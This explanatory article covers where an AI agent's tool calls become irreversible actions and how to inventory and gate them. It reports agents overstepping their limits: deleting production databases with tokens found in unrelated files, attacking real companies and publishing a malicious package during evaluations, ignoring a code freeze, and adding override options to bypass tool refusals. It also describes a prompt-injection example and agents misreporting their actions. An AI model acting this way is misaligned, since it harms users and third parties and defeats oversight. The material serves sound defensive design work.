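# Where an AI Agent's Output Becomes Irreversible Action, and Where to Require Confirmation

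## What happens between a model's text and an effect in the world?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. The tools are ordinary software that might search a mailbox, edit a file or place an order. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of an agent, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its Claude models, offers a workable one. It defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it do things such as run code, call outside programs or send messages to other agents.

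A model without tools only produces text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) writes that such a model suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands", opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. This is slow, but it puts a person between every suggestion and its effect. Connecting the model to tools removes that person unless a designer puts one back. Designers therefore have to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval first, and where an automated check or a way to undo the action would give better protection. To decide, they need to know where in a deployment generated text turns into action, and at which of those places the action can't be undone.

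### From a sentence to a tool call

Suppose a project manager types a request to an agent: tell the supplier that Thursday's delivery has moved to Friday. The program around the model passes this request on, together with a list of the available tools. Each entry in the list has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs that the tool accepts. The model then generates something like this:

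```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "orders@supplier.example",
    "subject": "Delivery moved to Friday",
    "body": "Thursday's delivery will now take place on Friday."
  }
}
```

A tool call is a structured request that other software executes. Until that software runs it, a call to send an email is only text, and no email exists. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

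Engineers call the program around the model the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that enables a model to act as an agent by processing inputs, coordinating tool calls and returning results. Cloudflare, which sells infrastructure for running agents, also includes assembling the model's instructions and handling approvals among the harness's usual duties. In the email example, the harness extracts three things from the model's response, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists as the tool's name, its inputs and an identifier for matching the result to the request. The harness then runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a response without a tool call. A single response can also contain several calls and so set off several actions.

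Some tools, including web search and a code-running service, are an exception to this order of events because they run on the model provider's own computers. Anthropic notes that their operations have usually finished by the time the customer's program receives the response. A check in the customer's harness would then come too late. Only the provider, or a setting that switches the tool off in advance, could have stopped the action.

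Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for finding and calling outside tools. An MCP server sits between the AI application and a service such as Gmail and translates between them. The harness first requests the server's list of tools, then sends calls in a fixed format much like the one above. MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits when they announced the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The standard makes it easy to give an agent new powers, and those powers can change after deployment because the specification allows a server's list of tools to change.

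### Permission and credentials

Before running the call, the harness can apply a permission rule that lets the call run, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such rules in the company's programming agent. Tools that only read or search files run without approval because they cannot change anything. By default, the harness asks for approval before it runs other commands or modifies files, though users can add standing permissions for particular commands. For the supplier email, a sensible rule might hold any message to an address outside the company.

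But a rule can only act on what reaches the harness. If the agent works through a browser instead of a dedicated email tool, the harness may receive only the screen coordinates of a mouse click, so a rule that matches the name "send_email" will not catch a click on the Send button.

The MCP standard leaves the choice of rule to whoever builds the application. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show the inputs before sending them. The protocol prescribes no particular way of involving the user. Servers can label their tools to help with the decision. A post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that a harness might approve a tool automatically if a trusted server labels it read-only and ask for confirmation if the label is "destructive". But the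 server's developer writes those labels, so the specification requires applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Under the 2026 version of MCP, a server can also respond to a call by requesting further input, such as a confirmation. The application then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. A database owner, for instance, can use this to request confirmation before a deletion even where the harness would have allowed the call, though users may not read the request carefully.

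Once the rule allows the call, the tool needs a credential (a password, key or access token) that the outside service accepts as proof of permission. The sample request in Google's *Create and send draft emails*, a guide for Gmail developers, includes an access token in its header. The mail service treats a request with the manager's token as coming from the manager. Google accordingly says that its own Gmail connection for agents inherits the user's permissions. Tokens come with scopes, which limit what the holder may do. Users approve the scopes when they install an application, and Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scopes that meet the application's needs.

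A tool's credential can permit actions that the tool itself does not offer. Google's *MCP Reference* lists tools in its Gmail MCP server for creating drafts, searching mail and managing labels, but none for sending. Yet Google's setup instructions request the gmail.compose scope, which Google lists as sufficient for the call that sends a draft. An agent that has only this server cannot send the supplier anything. If it also had a command line on a machine where it could read the token, it could send the message with a few lines of code.

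### The commit point of an email

The commit point is the last point at which someone can stop an action before it takes effect outside the agent. Every step described so far comes before it. The model has generated a request, the harness has parsed it, and a rule has allowed it, but the manager could have prevented the email at any of these steps.

Gmail makes the boundary easy to see because it separates drafts from sent messages. Creating a draft stores an unsent message in the manager's account, where the manager can read it, replace it or leave it alone. Sending it takes a second call. The commit point here is when the harness releases that second call, because the message then goes to mail servers the harness does not control.

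The mail system has its own, slightly later boundary. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing mail between servers, makes the supplier's server responsible for delivering or relaying the message once it accepts the message with the reply "250 OK". The server must not then lose the message for frivolous reasons, such as a later crash. The standard has no command for recalling a message after this reply. A mail service that holds outgoing messages for a few seconds delays the commit point by that long, but the commit point can be no later than the reply from the supplier's server.

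According to Google, a program that sends an email draft can either send it unchanged or replace the message in the same request. So a manager who read and approved the draft has not necessarily approved the email that goes out. A confirmation protects the manager only if it applies to the call that sends the email and shows the final text and recipient.

### What comes back

After the commit point, other people and systems react. A dispatcher at the supplier reads the email and reassigns a driver. The supplier's booking software may pick up the new date automatically, or an agent at the supplier may read the email and act on it. If the date was wrong, the manager can send a correction, but this does not erase the first email, and by then the driver may have another job.

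The harness reports to the model that the message went out, and later the supplier's reply arrives in the mailbox, where the agent may read it. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads to redirect what it does. Suppose the reply contains a line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to forward all recent invoices to another address. Because the model receives the manager's request and the supplier's email as text in the same conversation, it may treat the planted line as part of its task. The resulting tool call is well formed, so if no rule stops it, the harness runs it with the manager's credentials, as it ran the first one.

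Prompt injection is only one possible cause of a dangerous call. Anthropic also lists agents that go further than the user wanted in order to finish a task, agents that mistake a shared resource for their own, and models that pursue a goal of their own. The company's remedy in each case is to block the action. An advantage of placing a check just before the commit point is that it only has to determine whether the action should go ahead, not why the model generated the call.

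### The same text in three places

Whether a model's text is harmless or has an irreversible effect depends on the system that receives it. Suppose a model writes a one-line command that deletes a folder of customer records. In a chat window without tools, nothing happens until someone copies the command into a terminal and presses Enter, and most people would at least glance at it first.

If the model has a tool that runs commands inside a sandbox, a disposable copy of the system, the same line deletes the folder only in that copy. The operator then throws the copy away and starts a new one. The originals are safe only if the sandbox is properly sealed off. If it shares a disk with the real system or contains a working password for the real database, the deletion can reach them.

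On a live server, the same line deletes the records that customers and staff are using. Recovering them depends on whether someone made a backup, how old it is, and whether the agent's credential could delete the backup too.

Nothing in the command distinguishes these cases, so a check that examines only its wording misses the most important fact about it. The model may not have the information either, since in Anthropic's system it receives a tool's schema and results but never the code behind the tool. The company that provides the model can't always tell either. In its review of agent use, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not determine whether the financial trades its models ordered were executed or simulated. The people who connected the tools are best placed to find out.

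### Wrong answers and wrong actions

If a model in a chat window gives the manager the wrong delivery date, the manager can check it, ask again or ignore it. A wrong answer does harm only when somebody relies on it, but a wrong action has already changed something by the time anyone reads about it, and ignoring it doesn't reverse the change.

The agent's own account of its work is a poor guide to whether it has only given an answer or has taken an action. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The opposite mismatch is just as possible and more dangerous, because the agent's closing message may mention a draft when the harness has actually sent the email. The manager can correct the wrong statement, which is only an answer, but the email is an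 action that the manager will discover in the sent folder or hear about from the supplier.

Three properties largely determine how much a wrong action matters.

An action is reversible to the degree that people with the authority to undo it can restore the previous state. A user can restore a file from the trash with a click, but the delete command in Google's *Gmail API . users . drafts* immediately and permanently deletes a draft instead of moving it to the trash.

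Blast radius is the most that one wrong action or run could affect, given the agent's access. For example, a mistaken message can confuse the whole company if the agent has access to the all-staff mailing list, but only one colleague if that is the only person the agent can write to.

Oversight latency is the time between a wrong action and an effective intervention by a person or an automatic system. If an agent starts sending faulty invoices on Friday evening and nobody stops it until Monday morning, the oversight latency is about two and a half days.

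These properties can vary independently. Nobody can unsend a thank-you note that went to the wrong colleague, but the mistake does little harm. A mistaken change to an online price list takes a minute to reverse, but if it stays up over a weekend, hundreds of customers may order at the wrong price, and restoring the old list does not cancel their orders.

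## How do you list every point where an agent can act?

A team can judge an action's reversibility, blast radius and oversight latency only if it knows the agent can take that action. It therefore needs an inventory with a row for every kind of action the agent could perform. Each row records which system the action changes, where its commit point is and what happens next.

### Five steps

1. List the credentials. For every password, key and access token within the agent's reach, note which service accepts it and everything that service would let the holder do.
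2. List the tools and their arguments. An argument is an input that the model fills in, such as a recipient or an amount. Note the widest range of values that the tool accepts, and if the agent can start other agents, add their tools too.
3. Trace each tool to the system it changes. Follow the call through the harness and any MCP server to the database, account or machine that will be different afterwards, and check whether that is a test copy or the live one.
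4. Find the commit point. Note the last place where someone could stop the action, and who controls that place.
5. Record what the change triggers next. Other software may react to it without any further call from the agent.

Credentials come first because a list of tools covers only what the designers meant to offer, and a token may permit more, as the token for Google's Gmail server does. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, warns in *Agentic AI* (2025) that agents can inherit excessive permissions from a user's session or a service's token. If a credential permits more than any tool needs, the team can replace it with a narrower one. Otherwise, the extra permissions need their own rows.

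The people who build an agent rarely know enough to fill in every row. A tool's developer can tell them which database the tool writes to, but perhaps only the warehouse staff know that another program reads that database every evening. If nobody is sure what a call affects, the team can run it once on a dummy record and check every connected system for changes.

### A shop's support agent

Suppose an online shop has a support agent with six tools. Its inventory might look like this:

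| Action | Tool call and arguments | What it changes | Commit point | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | `get_order(order_id)` | Nothing in the shop's records | The harness runs the query | The customer's details enter the conversation, and later calls can include them |
| Edit an address | `edit_address(order_id, address)` | The order database | The harness sends the update | Warehouse software prints a label with the new address |
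| Refund up to 500 euros | `refund(order_id, amount)` | The shop's account with its payment provider | The harness sends the request to the provider | Accounting software records the refund, and the provider notifies the customer |
| Email one customer | `email_customer(customer_id, text)` | One mailbox | The harness releases the message to the mail service | The customer may act on the message, and any reply enters the conversation |
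| Email all 50,000 customers | `email_all(text)` | 50,000 mailboxes | The newsletter service releases each batch | Replies, complaints and orders arrive |
| Delete a customer record | `delete_customer(customer_id)` | The customer database | The harness sends the deletion | Connected systems delete their copies |

Some of these actions can still be corrected or stopped after they start. The address edit takes effect in the database at once, but the parcel doesn't go to the wrong place until the warehouse ships it, so the shop can correct the mistake before then if someone notices. The newsletter has a separate commit point for each batch, so an employee who stops it halfway can still keep it from reaching the remaining customers.

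The 500-euro limit also needs checking, because the refund software may not enforce it. In a training example from the security company Snyk, developers meant to cap a support agent's refunds at one month's subscription fee. They wrote the cap into the model's instructions but not into the refund software, so a customer who persuaded the model could get a larger refund. If the shop has made the same mistake, the row should read "refund any amount".

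Even an enforced cap may apply only to a single call. An agent that calls the refund tool 40 times in one run can pay out 20,000 euros, and one that calls `email_customer` in a loop can reach every customer without using `email_all`. Each row therefore needs a limit per run as well as per call.

Actions that are harmless separately can also do damage together. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues the reason. No attacker is involved, and every tool works as its developer intended. The shop's agent could make a similar mistake by looking up one customer's order and emailing the details to another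 customer.

Someone should therefore go through the tools in pairs. Six tools make 36 ordered pairs, counting each tool followed by itself, and a person could check those in an afternoon. Sixty tools make 3,600, and longer sequences add many more. This growth is a good reason to give an agent one narrow job. Doshi and colleagues also prefer task-specific agents, arguing that precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent with a wide scope.

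### Four causes and one list

Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal of its own. In one overeager case from its incident log, an agent tried to share a script for debugging on a public code-sharing service, although the user might have considered the script confidential.

Another case in the log could count as an honest mistake. A user of a shared computing cluster asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

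An attacker could carry out a prompt injection in the shop by planting instructions in an order's delivery notes, which the agent reads when it looks up the order. Anthropic wrote in its account of Claude Code's auto mode that it did not see misalignment in practice.

The inventory is the same for all four causes, so a team doesn't have to settle which is most likely before it starts listing. A wrong refund requires the same credential and the same request to the payment provider whether it results from a planted instruction or a misread order number.

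The cause does affect how likely the action in each row is to go wrong, and with which arguments. A careless agent might refund the order next to the right one, whereas an attacker would have the agent refund the attacker's own order for the full 500 euros. Attackers and overeager agents may also use powers unrelated to the task, so a team that lists only the actions its agent needs will miss these.

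### What existing methods add

Security engineers often look for dangers in a system by drawing a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves between programs, data stores and outside parties, with lines marking where trust changes. They then go through the diagram using STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six threats: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

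The diagram is very useful for the third and fourth steps of the inventory because it shows which systems the agent's calls can reach. Any arrow from the agent to an outside system may contain a commit point. The checklist is less useful. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong order with a valid credential, it hasn't posed as anyone or gained any new privilege, so the mistake fits none of the six categories well. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers STRIDE a good starting point but finds that it doesn't model agents' autonomous behavior well. OWASP also says that engineers must expand it or map it to AI weaknesses.

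OWASP's own guide lists 17 threats to agents and includes questions to help readers find the relevant ones. Its most useful warning for an inventory is that agents can chain tools in unexpected ways and so get around restrictions that each tool enforces separately. But the guide mostly assumes an attacker. For instance, it defines tool misuse as occurring when attackers manipulate an agent.

The shorter list that OWASP released in December 2025 is broader on this point. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* includes ambiguous instructions among the sources of tool misuse, which can cover honest mistakes. The list also draws on experience. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) name a known case for six of the ten risks. A team can use the list to find dangers it has overlooked, but not to work out which of the shop's own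 tools reaches 50,000 people.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes Huang's alternative to STRIDE, called MAESTRO. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the market of applications in which agents operate. Engineers list the threats in each layer, look for threats that cross layers, rate them by likelihood and impact, and then plan and monitor countermeasures. Working through the layers makes it harder to overlook parts of the system that a list of tools leaves out, such as the monitoring software or the servers the agent runs on.

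However, none of MAESTRO's six steps involves finding the point where an action takes effect or checking whether anyone could undo it. *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the Alliance released for open review in June, has ten layers in three domains. More layers mean more work, and Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, complain that developers are already putting agents into production without threat models.

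System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that doesn't assume an attacker. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the observation that accidents can happen when every component works as its designers intended. In one of its examples, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software switched to a better-placed missile, as it was designed to do, and fired a live one.

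An analyst using STPA first defines the losses to prevent, then draws the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. In an agent deployment, the model and harness together are a controller, a tool call is a command and the tool's result is feedback. The next stage is to find the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in some particular context. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out four situations to consider for every command, and all four apply to the shop:

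- The controller doesn't give the command. The agent never corrects an address, and the parcel goes to the customer's old home.
- The controller gives the command and causes a hazard. The agent refunds the wrong order.
- The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The agent deletes a customer's record while a refund to that customer is still pending.
- The command lasts for the wrong length of time. The newsletter keeps going out after someone has spotted the error in it.

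The inventory alone would have missed the uncorrected address, because it lists only the actions an agent can take and leaves out failures to act. Such failures also matter when designing gates, because a gate that delays an urgent correction can cause harm.

STPA also requires analysts to specify context. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a car's computer commanding a shift to park while the vehicle is moving. The command is normal, and it is dangerous here only because the vehicle is moving.

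Doshi and colleagues show how a team might turn such an analysis into enforceable rules. Their rules for a calendar agent always forbid some sequences, such as private data flowing into an email, and require others, such as notifying every attendee after a change. The agent runs safe sequences without asking, and the user decides the ambiguous or high-stakes ones. To apply these rules automatically, software would need reliable labels on every tool and piece of data, which the researchers propose making mandatory in MCP.

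They tested the idea on a formal model of the system. Without the rules, a checking program quickly found a sequence that leaked private data into an external email. With the rules, it found no violation in any sequence up to a fixed length. They still planned to build software that enforces the rules on a working agent.

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found everything that older hazard analyses found, and more, at a much lower cost, but they are describing their own method, and the comparisons did not involve AI agents. A stronger reason to use it here is that it fits the problem, since a tool call is a command and many of the worst outcomes require no attacker. But STPA doesn't identify commit points either, and an analyst can only examine the commands that someone has thought to list.

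### Commit points that inventories miss

A general-purpose shell is the hardest tool to list because it runs any command the model writes. Its single row in the inventory covers everything the agent's account on the machine can do. When a user turns on auto mode, Anthropic's software drops any standing permission that lets the agent run arbitrary code, including blanket access to the shell and to script interpreters such as Python. The company acknowledges that any list of such permissions will be incomplete.

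A team therefore does better to list the files the account can change, the network addresses it can contact and the credentials it can read than to try to list every dangerous command. The team can also remove the shell. Google's guidance for app developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommends giving a model a minimal set of tools and distinguishes granular functions from open-ended ones. The shop's refund tool is granular, whereas a tool that runs any database command would be open-ended and would make the other rows of the table almost meaningless.

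Credentials stored in files are easy to miss because nobody gave them to the agent. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files and environment variables (settings that programs on a machine can read) for other tokens. Any token it found might have belonged to a different task. Before deployment, someone should run the same search on the agent's machine, then either remove each credential or add the actions it allows to the inventory.

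Requests that seem only to read can also have effects. To fetch a web page, the agent sends an address to a server, and the address can contain data such as a customer's email address or a password. The server's owner receives that data before the page comes back. Anthropic's tests of its automatic checks include attempts to smuggle out credentials in this way. Some links also perform an action when a program opens them, such as confirming a subscription, because website developers can ignore the convention that fetching a page should change nothing. An agent that can open any address therefore needs a row for sending data as well as one for reading it.

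Automatic triggers extend an action's effects beyond the system the agent touched. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. On a ferry, every parked car moves with its engine off. The rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Neither the ferry operator nor the rental company would have found this problem by listing only its own actions. In the shop, the team has to ask which programs read the order database, and then which programs read their results.

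### Environments wrongly believed to be simulated

A team may leave a whole environment off its list because it believes nothing there is real. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports three such cases, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

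In the case with the most serious impact, according to Anthropic's July assessment, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the real company in four runs, gained access to several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

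Claude Mythos 5 treated PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, as part of the simulation and published a malicious package there. The package stayed online for about an hour, during which 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs packages to check them for malware. Through it, the model reached one of the company's databases. The model had not known the company existed, but the scanner installed the package automatically.

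An internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's application. It stopped once it identified the system as real. Its stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued.

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system after it was unable to abort its task. It changed account settings and accessed personal data, according to a summary by the security site OffSeq.

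Anthropic's explanation changed between the two reports. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models had apparently believed everything was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It now calls both tendencies misalignment, although it found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task. It also regretted relying on the models' own statements about what they believed.

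Further tests supported the revised view. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it.

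These conditions were unusual because the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products. The company considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But any inventory could have the same gap. If the shop tries out its support agent in a "test" system that contains the live key to its payment account, any refunds the agent issues will be real, even if the model behaves well.

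In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration. It now asks its partners to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to keep access keys outside it. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way.

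Anthropic also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is false, a model that discovers this has no instruction to stay offline. For the inventory, a team should test the boundary by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and repeat the test whenever the configuration changes.

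## When do deletions and code changes become permanent?

Programming tools offer many ways to undo mistakes. An agent that writes code benefits from these too, but each one covers only certain files or lasts only for a certain time. The most widely used is Git, which records successive versions of a project's files. Programmers call each saved version a commit, which is unrelated to an action's commit point.

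The table follows a change from a developer's own machine to a service that customers use.

| Operation | What restores the earlier state | When that stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Local edit: changing a file on the developer's machine | The editor's undo function, or the last version in Git | The editor has closed and Git never had a copy of the file |
| Commit: saving a version in the project's history | An earlier commit | Someone deletes the folder that holds the history |
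| Push: copying commits to a shared server | A new commit that reverses the change | The commit contained a password, and others have copied it |
| Force-push: replacing the server's history with a different one | A copy of the old history on another machine | No other machine has a copy, and the server has cleared its own |
| Merge: combining one line of work with another | A commit that reverses the merge | The merge has set off a deployment, or later work depends on it |
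| Package publication: offering code for others to install | Nothing does so fully, though the publisher can withdraw the package | Someone installs it |
| Deployment: putting a new version into service | The previous version | The new version has changed data or contacted customers |
| Database migration: changing a database's structure | A reverse migration, or a backup if the change deleted data | There is no backup from before the change |
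| Volume deletion: removing the virtual disk that holds a database | The hosting company's recovery period, or a backup stored elsewhere | The period ends and the backups have gone too |

A developer can usually recover a Git commit after a hard reset, a command that returns the project to an earlier version, because Git keeps a local log of recent versions for at least 30 days by default. But a hard reset also overwrites edits that the developer hasn't yet saved in Git, and Git can't restore those because it has no copy of them.

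*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons not to rely on Git to undo an agent's work. Git doesn't cover files outside the project, and it skips files the developer has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which the agent can delete along with the rest of the project.

A push can deploy code to a live service. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), a release note from a company that hosts applications and databases, describes a setting that triggers a deployment when code is pushed to a particular branch. With this setting on, the push is the commit point for the live service, and a gate (any check that must pass before an action runs) on the agent's deployment tool would never run.

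Restoring an earlier version of a program doesn't restore old data. If a faulty update to the shop's software has overwritten 500 addresses, the previous version will read the wrong addresses.

Migrations raise the same problem. Removing a database column deletes every value in it, and a reverse migration only recreates the column empty. Suppose the shop's last backup ran at 2 a.m. and an agent removes a column at 3 p.m. Restoring the whole backup would lose 13 hours of orders. The shop could instead copy just that column from the backup, but it would still lose any values customers entered after 2 a.m.

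### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, a programming agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers were using. The company's founder and its hosting company, Railway, have both published accounts of the deletion.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single request with the instruction `volumeDelete`. Railway's software deleted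 the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such explanations are weak evidence of why a model acted. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a person reading the raw request would also have had to look up which volume it was.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive Git commands, such as force-push and hard reset, unless the user asked for them. The deletion was a web request, not a Git command, so even a filter that strictly enforced this rule would not have blocked it.

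Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He also writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He acknowledges that this token had access to the whole account because the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

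A token limited to staging would have protected the live database. But neither account describes an ordinary token that could only change domains. If PocketOS needed to manage its live service's domains, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

Crane and Abdelwahab also give different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted with it, and that his latest restorable copy was three months old. He spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site.

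Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both sides confirmed the recovery, and that it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full". Crane had published his account before the recovery, when Railway had been unable to tell him for more than 30 hours whether it was possible. PocketOS had no way to reverse the deletion without help from Railway's staff.

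Another customer seems to have been less fortunate. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes the same `volumeDelete` request being sent on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. The customer meant to remove one of two conflicting volumes but chose the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The company's 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions from its dashboard, the web page for managing services. The thread doesn't mention a recovery.

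If Railway kept disaster backups for all its customers, as Abdelwahab writes, a copy of this customer's data may have existed. A team therefore shouldn't count a backup as a way to undo an agent's mistakes unless the team can restore it without the host's help or the host has firmly committed to restoring it.

Railway has since extended its 48-hour undo window, the time after an action during which someone can still reverse it, to deletion requests from programs. Railway emails the customer a restoration link, so the window helps only if somebody reads the email in time. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon and nobody reads the email until Monday, the data could be unrecoverable.

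Files may also be unreadable after a volume is restored within its undo window. In July, a customer reattached a deleted volume before its window closed but could not read the files, according to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), another thread on the forum. The only way to find out whether a window works is to delete a dummy volume and restore it. Other hosts may offer no window at all. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that deletion cannot be undone.

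### A live database in place of a disposable one

Some migration tools wipe a database as part of their normal work. One is Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on the company's blog, explains that older versions of Prisma plan a migration by replaying all the earlier ones in a "shadow database". Prisma wipes this database at the start of every run without asking, because it is meant to be disposable. Prisma usually creates it automatically, but with some hosting companies the developer has to supply an address. If that address belongs to the live database, Prisma wipes the live database.

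One Reddit user reported this in July 2026, and the only evidence is that user's word. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The user was reworking some pages of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, with permission to run commands and fix problems. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address.

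The command reset all 22 tables, which held user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables disappeared because the project's outdated migration files didn't include them. Backups restored only part of the data, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the developer eventually recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Prisma already asked for explicit confirmation when it detected a popular agent running its reset command, according to its *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*. But the agent in July ran a different command, whose name suggests a harmless comparison. A simple automated check that refused to use any address on a list of live databases as the shadow database could have worked better here.

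The agent also didn't have to search for a credential, as the one at PocketOS did, because the user had supplied it. Sometimes an agent gets access that nobody deliberately gave it. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent wiping the company's own production database with a Prisma command. The agent was working in a folder whose settings file contained the production database's address, and it picked up that address automatically. Without that file, the company writes, the same command would have run on a local database and done no damage.

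Such losses go back at least to July 2025, when an agent on the programming platform Replit wiped a production database during a code freeze, a period when a team has agreed to make no changes. If a freeze is only an instruction, an agent with working credentials can still make changes.

Madden adds that a tool's own warnings can backfire. When a tool refuses to run a destructive command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the refusal, and an agent trying to finish its task may add that option. Madden is promoting Prisma 8, which has neither a reset command nor a shadow database, but the point applies to any tool with such an override, because a refusal that the agent can override doesn't work as a gate.

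### Folders that led somewhere else

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a single Reddit post that is no longer online, so this case also relies on one person's account.

The developer had asked the agent to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The first ten of the eleven tasks went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions. Junctions look like ordinary folders but point to a different place on the disk, in this case to the live files.

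The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* notes that the agent cleared out the old copy with a script it had written. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted what it found there. Only about 7,300 of the about 55,550 files it deleted were meant to be deleted.

The agent needed only permission to delete files on the developer's machine, not a password or token, because no outside service was involved. Asking for confirmation might not have helped, because a person would probably have seen a request to clear out a test folder, which was part of the task. A useful gate would have checked where each folder led before the agent deleted anything.

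The deletion also damaged the project's Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it had lost the stored contents needed to restore them. Commits on a separate server would have survived, as long as the agent couldn't delete them.

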